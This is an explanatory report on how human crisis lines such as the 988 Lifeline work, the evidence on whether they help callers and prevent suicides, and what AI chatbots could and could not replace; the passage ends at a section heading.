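# What is lost when AI replaces human peer support in crisis services

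## Crisis lines, peer supporters and the AI systems that could replace them

A crisis line connects people in acute distress with a trained human by phone, text or web chat. The person who answers, called the responder, may be a volunteer or a paid worker. People call about debt, bereavement, panic or loneliness as well as about wanting to die. The national line in the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, is free, open at all hours and doesn't require callers to give a name. In the past few years, people in crisis have also been able to write to chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and compose their own replies. A chatbot replies immediately, at any hour. The losses and gains for people in crisis if chatbots replaced responders depend first on what responders do.

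The volunteer line dates from 2 November 1953, when Chad Varah, a London vicar, answered the first call to the helpline that became Samaritans. Varah planned to counsel the callers himself while volunteers sat with those who were waiting, but many visitors told the volunteers their troubles and then felt no need to see him. Varah concluded, according to Samaritans, that the volunteers "were doing the clients more good than I was", and he handed the work over to them in February 1954.

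### One contact from start to end

Crisis lines differ in their methods. The 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres, is a convenient model because it publishes its rules in detail. A caller first picks a service from a menu, and the network sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. If nobody there answers within about two minutes (five for texts and chats), the call or message goes to a national backup centre, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Backup responders can handle the crisis but tend to know less about help near the caller.

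The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide for the centres, divides the conversation that follows into three phases. In the opening phase, the responder builds a connection and checks immediate safety. Within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text exchange, the responder asks whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Responders ask everyone these questions, whatever the person called about, but may change the wording as long as they obtain the same information. Asking about recent days lets people talk about earlier suicidal thoughts before they are ready to admit to present ones. Asking about self-harm today is meant to find anyone who has, for instance, already taken pills, because the rest of the conversation then has to wait.

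The middle phase covers the most ground. The responder listens to the person's account, clarifies what is missing, and works with them on the problem that prompted the call. If the person reports suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of killing oneself with or without a plan or intent, the responder must also carry out a safety assessment. This covers desire to die, intent to act, capability of acting, and "buffers", the things that hold a person back. The assessment leads to a safety plan, a short list of steps to take if the thoughts return, which the person should ideally have in writing. The plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and how to make the surroundings safer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) describes a survey in which two-thirds of 437 adult callers recalled working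 out a plan with the responder.

In the closing phase, the responder may offer a referral to a local service, which the caller can decline, or a warm transfer, in which the responder connects the caller directly to the next service. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires centres to follow up with anyone who has had suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours. The centre must offer two further conversations, should hold the first 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, and must try at least three times to reach the person.

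Imminent risk is a responder's judgment that a person is likely to attempt suicide very soon unless something changes. In these cases, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the responder to seek the person's cooperation and use the least invasive help that will keep them safe. The 988 rules count only police, firefighters and ambulance crews as emergency services. They treat a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health help to people where they are, as an alternative to consider first. Emergency dispatch, in the broad sense of sending help to the person, covers both. Responders may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person cannot or will not act to stay safe or when an attempt is already in progress. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours. The centre must confirm that the emergency crew found the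 person, and a supervisor reviews each such decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. Vibrant Emotional Health (2024), the nonprofit that administers the network, reports that only a small percentage of calls lead to contact with emergency services, though the rate varies between studies.

These steps describe a contact as it should go. A chatbot would fit easily into greeting, listening, asking about suicide and drafting a plan, because these happen through conversation, which a language model can produce. It would not fit as easily into dispatch, the follow-up call and the supervisor's review, which need an organisation with staff on duty, working ties to local emergency services and some way of reaching the person again.

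### Volunteers, paid counsellors and peers

About 22,000 volunteers run Samaritans in the UK and Ireland. Crisis Text Line, in the United States, also relies on volunteers, who take about 15 hours of online training, commit to 200 hours of conversations and have a supervisor on hand during every shift. In the 988 network, by contrast, most centres that responded to a mid-2025 survey had only paid staff. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 159 centre leaders who replied, 118 had only paid staff and 41 used at least some volunteers. NRI's *New Profile Report* (2025), which covers state support for crisis centres, describes the people who answer as clinically trained, but the network's minimum standards list no clinical licence and require everyone who takes contacts to pass 988's own training.

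A peer supporter is a responder who draws openly on personal experience of mental illness, suicidality or addiction. SAMHSA (2023), the US agency that oversees 988, defines peer support as help that people in similar situations give and receive, based on shared understanding and respect. Its model standards recommend 40 to 60 hours of training for peer specialists, according to SMI Adviser, which is around three or four times what Crisis Text Line asks of a volunteer. Peer supporters are best suited to warmlines, which are phone or text services for people who want support but are not in an emergency. Copeland Center (2024), an organisation that supports US warmlines, lists everyday stress, anxiety and loneliness as typical reasons to call and says trained peers staff many of these lines.

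In ordinary use, "peer support" is a much looser term that covers all non-clinical human help, including help from a volunteer who has never been suicidal, or who has been but keeps it private. The distinction affects what callers would lose to AI. If a chatbot replaced a warmline's peer supporters, callers would lose both a human listener and someone who had been through something similar. On most crisis lines they would lose only the human listener, since they wouldn't have heard about the responder's own past anyway. Evidence that shared experience helps callers is therefore not evidence that simply having a human listener helps, or vice versa.

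### Demand, staffing and waits

The 988 Lifeline received 23.3 million contacts between its launch in July 2022 and spring 2026, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), a review by the US health-policy research organisation KFF. These were 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats. Since late 2025 the line has often taken close to 700,000 contacts a month or more, compared with 277,407 in June 2022, the last full month before the launch. In July 2025 the federal government closed the line's dedicated option for LGBTQ+ youth, which had accounted for a tenth of all contacts, but demand kept rising. The option was working again by 1 October 2026, when Gebbia welcomed its return in *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support* (2026). About 370 of the 573 crisis centres in the United States were outside the 988 network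 in 2024.

In the survey of 988 centres by Matthews and colleagues, 102 of the 144 leaders who answered a question about staffing (71%) called their centre understaffed, and 89% of all respondents had difficulty finding the money to hire. Recruiting was a problem for 86% of centres with only paid staff and 66% of those with some volunteers. State officials interviewed by the federal auditors blamed stressful work, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours.

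The strain shows less in calls than in texts. GAO found that from July 2022 to September 2025 the monthly average wait on a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds, and the share of calls answered rose from about 83% to about 90%. For texts, the monthly average wait ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, with the worst delays during a surge in the summer of 2024. Answer rates for calls also varied widely by state, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025. The network routed some 460,000 calls that month, so at a 90% answer rate roughly 46,000 ended before anyone picked up, though some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost the connection.

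### How AI enters

Chatbots differ in how they produce replies and in what they are for. A scripted chatbot selects from replies its makers approved in advance, so it has little to offer when a user writes something they did not foresee. A generative chatbot composes each reply with a language model, so it can respond to anything, but nobody has checked its replies beforehand. Companies market some chatbots, such as Woebot and Replika, for wellbeing or companionship. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are generative and were not designed as counsellors, but most people who talk to AI about their mental health seem to use them.

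AI can reach a person in crisis by three routes, and they raise different problems.

- A service can replace its responders with a chatbot, as a US eating disorders helpline set out to do in 2023. Here an organisation makes the decision and can answer for it. The 988 standards contain no rule about AI, but they do forbid centres to put an automated attendant between callers and staff, or to let anyone without training answer.
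- People can turn to a chatbot instead of a line. No service decides this, and none may know that it has happened.
- AI can assist a human who still holds the conversation, for example by suggesting wording or by moving an urgent message up the queue.

The first two are replacement and the third is assistance. The second already involves the most people. In the United States, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to a RAND study reported by The Washington Times (2026). Most had told nobody. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported in November that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it, as have almost half of those in severe distress. Use was much lower in an English survey of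 adolescents, in which nearly 3% had turned to chatbots for mental health support, mostly alongside other help. The share was markedly higher among vulnerable young people, according to *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026). The gap between 3% and 19% is probably due in part to how researchers asked the question, and it would be unwise to rely on any single figure.

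It is harder to establish whether chatbot use takes people away from human help. The most direct evidence comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026), a Syracuse University survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, conducted in October 2025. About 35% used AI at least weekly for mental health concerns. Of the 511 in this group who had ever seen a mental health professional, about 28% said they had gone less often since they started using AI, 14% said they had gone more often and 57% noticed no change.

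The 28% may partly reflect therapy that had already ended. The figure was 35% among people who had left treatment and 16% among those still in it, and someone whose therapy has ended will see a therapist less whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase (26%) than a decrease. Respondents answered from memory, and they came from a commercial online panel that does not represent the country. The results for the 99 heavy users, who typically spent long stretches on these conversations several days a week, are more worrying. About half of those with a history of professional care had cut back on it, and people with suicidal thoughts had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. Still, when Ueda asked respondents to imagine having suicidal thoughts, every group, including heavy users, rated help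 from a human professional above help from AI.

The survey's question about changed habits covered visits to professionals but not calls to crisis lines, and giving up a therapist is different from giving up a helpline. The same survey has one suggestive finding about crisis lines, which is that respondents were far more likely to name AI than 988 as a source of support. The same researcher reports this in *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, under the name Ueda-Ballmer (2026).

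### What AI is compared with

Any claim that AI is better or worse than a crisis line should specify what the AI is being compared with. The comparison could be with a good human contact, one that goes as the 988 rules intend, or with an average one, where the responder may be tired, new or handling two chats at once. It could also be with a long wait, such as the 12 minutes that texters faced at the worst point in 2024, or with no contact at all. The same chatbot could be much worse than a good responder and still be much better than no contact.

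People who disagree about AI in crisis support are often comparing it with different things. When Samaritans (2026) tell users that AI "can never replace a real conversation", they are comparing it with an attentive listener who can hear a caller's voice crack. Harroe (2026), in *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, written for a British self-harm charity, starts from people who have nowhere else to go. Samaritans also report that in 2025 more than half a million people referred to the National Health Service's talking therapies never reached the front of the queue. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reports a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help fill the gap left by a shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound.

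Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Ueda-Ballmer points out that 988 is already free, open at all hours and available by text, yet many young adults still seem more at ease with a machine, perhaps because it feels less intimidating. If someone would never have called, the chatbot should still be compared with no contact, even if a responder would have picked up quickly. But if they would have called had the chatbot not been there, it should be compared with the average contact with a responder, and it has to do much better to count as a gain.

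The right comparison differs by route. A service considering replacing its staff with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with what its callers get now, including poor conversations and unanswered calls. For people who turn to a chatbot unprompted, the comparison depends on how many would otherwise have reached a human, which the Syracuse survey did not cover. It also depends on what happens after the chat, because a chatbot that persuades a reluctant user to call a crisis line has not replaced human support. MacPhee and Sgaier, in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, ask when AI is an endpoint for young people and when it leads to human care.

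## What happens to people who contact a human crisis line

People who contact a crisis line are usually less distressed by the end of the conversation, and most of those surveyed say it helped. It is much less certain that crisis lines prevent suicides, even though volunteers have answered them since the 1950s.

### Why the evidence is hard to gather

The standard test of a treatment is a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. Testing a crisis line this way would mean leaving some callers unanswered, including some who are suicidal. Zhu (2025) notes in *Lives on the Line*, an undergraduate economics thesis on the funding of 988, that researchers regard this as unethical. They can still randomise other things, such as which centres train their responders first, but these trials compare versions of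 a service and don't show how callers would have fared without one.

When callers are anonymous, researchers can't ring them back a month later or look for them in hospital and death records. *Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines* (2024), a review of 18 studies, found that anonymity made long-term follow-up difficult in most cases, though it may also be part of the reason people feel able to call. The review also found no agreement on what counts as success. Different teams have measured mood at the end of a call, satisfaction, referrals, later use of mental health services and later suicide attempts.

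Suicide is also rare, even among people who think seriously about it. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 14.3 million people in the United States had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 and 2.2 million attempted it. In 2023, 49,246 people died by suicide, or roughly one death a year for every 290 people with serious thoughts. Suppose a researcher could give 5,000 such people access to a crisis line and withhold it from another 5,000. About 17 people in the second group would die by suicide within a year. If the line prevented a tenth of suicides, the first group would have one or two fewer deaths, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

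Comparing callers with everyone else doesn't show whether a crisis line helps, because people who call are in more trouble to begin with. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, describe a Hong Kong study that used identity-card numbers to match older users of a telephone helpline with coroners' records. The suicide rate among male users was 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. Among women, it was 42.8 compared with 16.7. These figures don't show that the helpline caused suicides. The comparison could also mislead in the other direction if the people who never call are the ones with the least hope of being helped. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five Americans in crisis use 988, so callers and non-callers could differ considerably.

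### Studies from before 988

Hoffberg and colleagues screened 757 studies published between January 1990 and May 2018 and found 33 that measured whether a crisis line helped. They rated 80% of these at high risk of bias, meaning the way researchers ran the study could easily have distorted the result. They rated only the Hong Kong study as low risk. Nearly all the others concerned phone calls. Three covered web chat and none covered text lines.

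The ratings were poor for several reasons. Many studies left out the callers at highest risk. Most had no comparison group and measured the same people before and after. About half looked only at immediate outcomes, and those that tried to measure later ones tended to lose participants before follow-up. One study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec had one-week results for only 8.7% of the original sample.

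Only two of the 33 studies were randomised trials, and neither compared people who reached a crisis line with people who did not. One tested a training course for responders. The other, in Canada, compared four support programmes for people who had phoned a line because they were worried about a suicidal man. These callers reported fewer suicide attempts by the men at two and six months, whichever programme they had joined. However, one programme failed because too few families took part, and the paper's results table contained errors. Hoffberg and colleagues concluded that the research gives crisis lines "initial support", mostly for what happens during a call and shortly after it, and that high-quality evidence is lacking.

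*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, 2007), the best-known of the early studies, assessed 1,617 callers whom responders at eight American centres had classed as not suicidal. Callers' distress and hopelessness fell during the call, and had fallen further when the team reached 801 of them again within three weeks. Of the 460 or so who had made a plan of action with the responder, all but 35 had carried out at least some of it. But nearly 12% of those the team reached said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since, which means some responders had missed them.

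*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises a companion study of suicidal callers. Callers' ratings of their own intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell between the start and end of the call. Over the next few weeks, hopelessness and pain kept falling but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again. Callers with the strongest intent to die at the end of the call were the most likely to be suicidal later.

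These falls in distress are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people tend to phone at their worst moment and would often feel somewhat better an hour later even without the call. This is less of a problem for changes during a call, since calls are short and few people recover from despair in half an hour without help. It is a serious problem for changes over the following weeks, when the crisis may have passed on its own.

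People who listen to calls also tend to see less change than callers report. In the Quebec study, raters listened in and scored suicidal urgency on a scale from vague thoughts to a definite plan for the next 24 hours. They judged that urgency stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in nearly 8%. Results were better at Kids Helpline in Australia, where two raters reviewed 100 taped calls and found a clear drop in suicidal thinking, though 14% of the young people were still suicidal at the end of the call.

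### Reports from callers, chatters and texters

Since 2018 researchers have mostly asked users directly. They have also begun to study chat and text services, which are the closest human equivalents to writing to a chatbot. The table lists the figures Gould and colleagues report from their own interviews and from earlier surveys.

| Service | Who answered, and how | Said the contact helped | Effect on suicidal thoughts or acts |
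|---|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline, phone (under its earlier name) | 437 suicidal adults, interviewed about two weeks later | Nearly 98% | 88.1% said it stopped them from killing themselves |
| Veterans Crisis Line | 155 users whom the line had referred to a suicide prevention team, interviewed | Nearly 82% | Nearly 83% of suicidal callers said it helped stop them |
| Lifeline chat (under its earlier name) | Suicidal chatters, by automated survey | 66.8% | Nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
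| Crisis Text Line | Texters of all kinds, by automated survey | Nearly 90% | Nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal by the end |

The surveys in the table differ too much in their methods and respondents to show whether the phone works better than chat, or whether hearing a voice explains any difference. Phone callers spoke to an interviewer and may have given kinder answers than they would have on an online form. They were also looking back over two weeks, while chat users had only just finished. Crisis Text Line's high score includes people who were never suicidal. The people who choose each channel also differ, and in the chat survey, users under 18 reported better results than older users.

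Gould and colleagues also give no response rates for the chat and text surveys. This matters because people who abandon a conversation in frustration are probably the least likely to fill in a form about it. If, hypothetically, a fifth of texters completed the survey, a 90% approval rating would mean that 18% of all texters had said the conversation helped, and we would know nothing about the 80% who didn't respond.

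Outcomes were also worse than average for some groups. Texters who scored above the clinical threshold for depression, anxiety or social isolation were less likely than others to find the conversation useful, and more likely to say they felt more depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal at the end. Black texters were slightly more likely than White texters to end up feeling more overwhelmed or suicidal, although they rated the conversation equally helpful.

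Hoffberg and colleagues describe less encouraging results from a Dutch study of 526 chats. The study used chat logs, so it did not depend on users filling in a form. The researchers judged that 20.2% of users seemed to feel better by the end and 33.1% did not. They also tried to track whether users' ambivalence about suicide had risen or fallen, but in 64.1% of chats the log contained too little information to tell. This may reflect the difficulty of reading someone's state from text, which chatbots also face, as much as it reflects the service.

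In an online survey, Samaritans callers in the UK gave answers broadly similar to those of the Americans. They reported feeling less alone, less afraid and less anxious after making contact, and more hopeful and more inclined to live.

### What 437 suicidal callers said

The fullest evidence from callers comes from interviews by Gould and colleagues, which are also the source of the safety plan figure that Pew cites. The interviews cover calls made between April 2020 and August 2021, before the Lifeline moved to the 988 number. The team chose 12 centres to include small, medium and large operations in each region of the country. On certain shifts, 114 responders asked suicidal adults at the end of the call whether a researcher could contact them.

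The responders asked 1,169 callers for permission, and 900 (77%) agreed. The team randomly selected 642 of these and excluded 22 as ineligible, mostly because they said they had not been suicidal during the call. Of the remaining 620, 437 completed an interview, 141 could not be reached and 42 declined. Random selection shouldn't distort the results, but the loss of callers who refused permission, could not be reached or declined the interview might. Because of these losses, the interviews represent only a little over half of the callers whom responders asked.

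Other callers never had the chance to take part. Responders did not ask anyone who needed emergency services, which excluded the callers in the most danger and probably some of the angriest, since emergency crews can arrive against a caller's wishes. The interviews also missed callers who hung up early and those who died before they could be interviewed. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that responders may have chosen whom to approach, and a responder might well hesitate to ask a favour at the end of a call that had gone badly.

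Even so, just over half of the 437 had attempted suicide before. About half said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called, and 42% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live.

Interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% of callers said it had helped, 71.7% "a lot" and 26.0% "a little". Seven people said it had made no difference, and three said it had made things a little worse. Asked how far the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6% said a lot and 18.5% a little. Seven said not at all, and 44 said the question did not apply because they had not been at risk of acting. Yet 40.8% had experienced suicidal thoughts again since the call, close to the 43.2% in the 2007 study. The thoughts had returned for 51.6% of those who had been extremely likely to act, compared with 27.9% of those who had been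 not at all likely to.

Nationally there is about one suicide death for every 45 people who attempt, so most of these callers would have survived even if all of them had made an attempt. The 88.1% is therefore not the share of lives saved. The answers are also partly inconsistent. When asked about their state at the time of the call, 111 people said they had been not at all likely to act on their suicidal thoughts, but only 54 of the 437 did not credit the call with stopping them (the seven, the 44 and three who gave no answer). At least 57 people must therefore have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call stopped them. They may have been expressing gratitude, or remembering the call differently from one question to the next.

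Callers can't know what would have happened without the call. Someone who felt desperate at midnight and better by morning will naturally credit the conversation, sometimes rightly. Interviews like these can show that callers valued the contact, that few of those who could be reached felt harmed by it, and that suicidal thoughts often persist or soon return even after a good call. They can't show how many callers would have got through the night alone. Nor does the 40.8% prove that the calls failed, because the figure might have been much higher without them.

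### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

The change to 988 in July 2022 let researchers avoid some of these problems. They could not withhold the line from anyone, but they could examine how suicide deaths changed nationwide when it became easier to reach and better funded. Death certificates also cover everyone, including people who would never answer a survey.

In April 2026, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues published a research letter in *JAMA* on youth suicide deaths after the launch of the 988 Lifeline. AJMC's health-care trade report, *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), gives the detailed results. The team applied a standard forecasting method, which projects from past trends and seasonal patterns, to national death records from January 1999 onwards. They estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide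 between July 2022 and December 2024 without the launch. They projected 39,901 deaths (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0%. Some press reports, including *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026), wrongly give the ages as 15 to 23.

An effect of this size is at least plausible. It amounts to about 146 fewer deaths a month, and the line was taking several hundred thousand contacts a month, so only one contact in a few thousand would have to prevent a death. No study based on interviews with callers could detect so rare an effect.

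But the forecast uses only past suicide figures, so the 11% would also include the effect of anything else that changed after mid-2022. Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work at Loyola University Chicago, raises the end of the pandemic as a possible explanation in *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, in the Miami Herald. The article adds that prevention programmes were starting in schools, in faith communities and on social media at around the same time. Patel's team reran the forecast without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. That makes it less likely that the pandemic had distorted the projection, but it doesn't rule out that young people's lives improved when the pandemic ended.

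The researchers also compared states. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, monthly calls increased by 146%, from 32,635 to 80,338, and suicides among young people were 18.2% below projection. In the ten with the smallest rise, monthly calls increased by 24%, from 39,835 to 49,226, and suicides among young people were 10.6% below projection. *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes this as a dose-response pattern, in which more use of the line goes with fewer deaths. It acknowledges that the pattern does not prove causation.

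In states where calls rose only modestly, suicides fell 10.6% short of projection, almost as much as in the country as a whole. A straight line through this group and the group with the 18.2% shortfall would put the shortfall at about 9% in a state where calls had not risen at all. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two points, and call counts leave out texts and chats, which young people often prefer. But if it is even roughly right, most of the national shortfall had nothing to do with extra calls. Possible explanations for that part include other changes in the country, a projection that was too high, or a benefit of 988 that doesn't depend on the number of calls, such as publicity that led people to seek help elsewhere.

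The difference between the two groups of states, 7.6 percentage points, is better evidence for 988 than the national total. But states did not end up in these groups by chance. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* quotes Ueda-Ballmer, the Syracuse researcher behind the survey on AI and help-seeking, who objects that states with higher uptake may also be the ones "investing more broadly in suicide prevention". The high-uptake states include New York, Connecticut, Maryland and Rhode Island, and the low-uptake states include Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Texas. These states differ in many ways that affect suicide, including gun ownership. That could matter because gun suicides reached a record high in 2025 while suicides by other means kept falling, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

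Patel's team also found that cancer deaths among young people did not change, so the fall in suicides was not part of a general improvement in survival or a quirk of the records. Among people aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below projection. The smaller fall in this group fits an effect of 988, but the fact that suicides fell at all again suggests that other factors were involved. If whatever caused the fall among older adults affected the young equally, it would account for 4.5 of the 11 points and leave about 2,600 fewer deaths that 988 could explain. That figure is probably too high, because the end of the pandemic is likely to have changed more for people in their teens and twenties than for older adults.

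The last comparison was with England, where youth suicides did not fall in the same way. Samaritans was taking calls there throughout, although Shastri reports that England had no comparable lifeline. England did lack a change like the move to 988. Hannah Wesolowski of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, told reporters that the contrasts with England and with older Americans had persuaded her. The English figures count against any explanation that would apply to both countries, including the simplest version of the claim that the end of the pandemic caused the decline. They are much weaker evidence against explanations specific to the United States.

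A later working paper, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, August 2026), reports contrary evidence. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare states that had failed to answer many of the calls routed to them before 988 with states that had answered nearly all of theirs. The states that had missed many calls had the most to gain from the new funding, so if local answering capacity saves lives, suicides should have fallen further there. Those states did answer more of their own calls after the launch, but suicide deaths did not fall detectably further than in other states, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run reduction. The paper also found no significant improvement in the wider population's mental health.

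This design has an advantage over the one in the *JAMA* letter because it sorts states by something fixed before the launch. Patel's team sorted them by how much use grew afterwards, which could reflect whatever else a state was doing about suicide. But this design addresses a narrower question. A call that a local centre missed could still go to a backup centre, so many callers in the states with large gaps were already reaching somebody. And if 988 helped every state equally, for example because the number is easy to remember, a comparison between states would not show the benefit.

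In Zhu's thesis, moving from the bottom quarter of states to the top quarter for spending per head on crisis centres was associated with 18.3% more calls and 1.5% fewer suicides. This is weak evidence that funding the centres prevents suicides, because Zhu found no significant effect on suicides from passing a funding law itself, and entered zeros where the government withholds small death counts for privacy.

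KFF's provisional figures show that suicides at all ages peaked in 2022, fell through 2024 and then rose by nearly 250, or about half a percent, in 2025, even as contacts with 988 kept growing. So small a rise is weak evidence against 988, but it does make it harder to argue that more contacts reliably lead to fewer deaths. 988 probably prevented some suicides among young people, but far fewer than 4,372, and it may have prevented none.

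All three studies measure the effect of improving an existing crisis line, and no study has measured the effect of removing the human responders from one. Before July 2022, Americans could already reach human responders at the Lifeline by calling a ten-digit number. Even if the improvements saved nobody, closing the country's crisis lines could still lead to more deaths.

### The conversation and the service around it

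If deaths did fall after 988 launched, nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the conversations, because the mortality studies can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the service. The launch brought a memorable number, publicity, more staff and about $1.5 billion in funding. Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told Shastri that much of the benefit came from support beyond the conversation, including local crisis teams, referrals to longer-term care and safety plans. She also thought that just having someone to call could save a life.

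The interviews by Gould and colleagues come closer, because callers rated separate parts of what the responder did. One scale measured connection, meaning whether the responder was welcoming, took time to listen, empathised and helped the caller feel less alone. Callers gave an average of nearly 14 out of 15. Each step up the scale was associated with about twice the odds of saying the call had helped a lot, and about a quarter lower odds of suicidal thoughts since the call. The scales for joint problem-solving and work on safety showed the same pattern. Receiving a referral for mental health care made no detectable difference to any of the outcomes. Callers who had made a plan for future crises were more likely to say the call had helped a lot (77% against 59%), but they were about as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts again.

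In callers' own accounts, how the responder talked with them was more closely tied to the outcome than the referral they left with. This association doesn't establish that the responder's approach caused the outcome. Callers rated both the responder and the result, and someone who feels better will tend to think well of everything about the call. Reports of suicidal thoughts since the call are less open to this distortion, though a person whose thoughts have come back may well remember the responder less warmly.

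Hearing a voice does not seem to be essential, since nearly nine in ten texters who answered the survey found the exchange helpful. They did know, or at least believed, that a person was writing back. Much of what callers valued, such as careful questions, attention and help with a plan, takes the form of words that a language model can also produce. These studies cannot settle whether people would value the same words as highly from a machine, because a human answered in every study. To find out, researchers would have to keep the replies the same and change who sends them, or who the caller believes is sending them.

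## What good responders do, and how often they fail

A chatbot that replaced responders would need to reproduce whatever in their conversations helps callers. Researchers have tried to identify what helps by listening to calls, training some responders before others, and asking callers what they remember. They have also recorded how often responders skip basic steps and how some harm callers.

### What raters heard

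The largest of these studies used silent monitoring, in which trained raters listen to live calls unannounced and score them. Between August 2003 and May 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centres in the Hopeline network, a forerunner of the Lifeline. They analysed the 1,431 that were crisis calls, comparing what the responder did with how the caller's state changed.

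Callers were more likely to improve when responders showed empathy and respect, took a supportive approach, made good contact, and used collaborative problem-solving, in which the responder and caller work out together what to do next. Callers also hung up less often on these responders, according to Hoffberg and colleagues. Active listening, which mostly means letting people talk and reflecting back what they have said, made no detectable difference. That counts against chatbots, since reflecting back is one of the easiest things for a language model to do. But it may only mean that most responders were already listening actively, which would leave the raters little variation to measure.

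These associations don't show that the responder's manner caused the improvement, because callers also affect how responders behave. Responders find it easier to be warm towards someone who is calming down and to make a plan with someone who wants one. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) uses reports from 132 responders on 491 calls in which they had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Responder and caller agreed on at least one step towards safety in 87.2% of calls when the caller was engaged, compared with 49.6% when engagement was low. The callers at highest risk tended to engage least. A responder who happened to get several of these callers in one night would look less skilled than a colleague who didn't.

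### A trial of training

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines which callers reach a responder with a particular skill. The training trial in Hoffberg and colleagues' review tested ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training), a commercial course in talking with people at risk of suicide. Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centres to receive the course at different times, so that they could compare trained centres with those still waiting. Raters monitored 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009. They did not know which centre they were hearing or how the responder had trained, and the responders did not know they were being monitored, according to LivingWorks (2016), which sells the course.

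By the end of the call, callers to ASIST-trained responders were more likely to seem less suicidal, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). They were also more likely to seem less overwhelmed (1.46), more hopeful (1.35) and less depressed (1.31). The confidence intervals for hope and depression only just exclude 1, which would mean no difference.

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 30 of every 100 callers to responders without ASIST seemed less suicidal by the end of the call, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.74 gives odds of 0.75, which corresponds to about 43 callers in 100. The course would then help 13 more callers per 100, an increase of a little over 40%, not 74%. The example is simplified, because the raters used a four-point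 scale.

Responders who took the ASIST course kept callers on the phone longer and were more likely to explore reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying. They also talked more about friends and family who could help. But they were no more likely to establish rapport, show empathy or let callers talk about their feelings, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014). They also didn't ask more often about suicide plans, intent or past attempts, and responders in both groups too often skipped these questions. Gould's team suggested that the centres' ordinary training already taught much of the same material, especially on assessing risk.

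The callers seemed better although the responders were not measurably warmer. The benefit probably came from what callers and responders talked about, or from the extra time, but the trial can't separate these because it randomized only who took the course. If the content of the conversation was responsible, that is encouraging for chatbot designers, because a chatbot could ask about reasons for living and stay as long as the caller wanted. But humans answered every call in this trial too, and the same questions might help less from a machine. The raters also judged only how callers seemed during the call, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

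### What callers remembered

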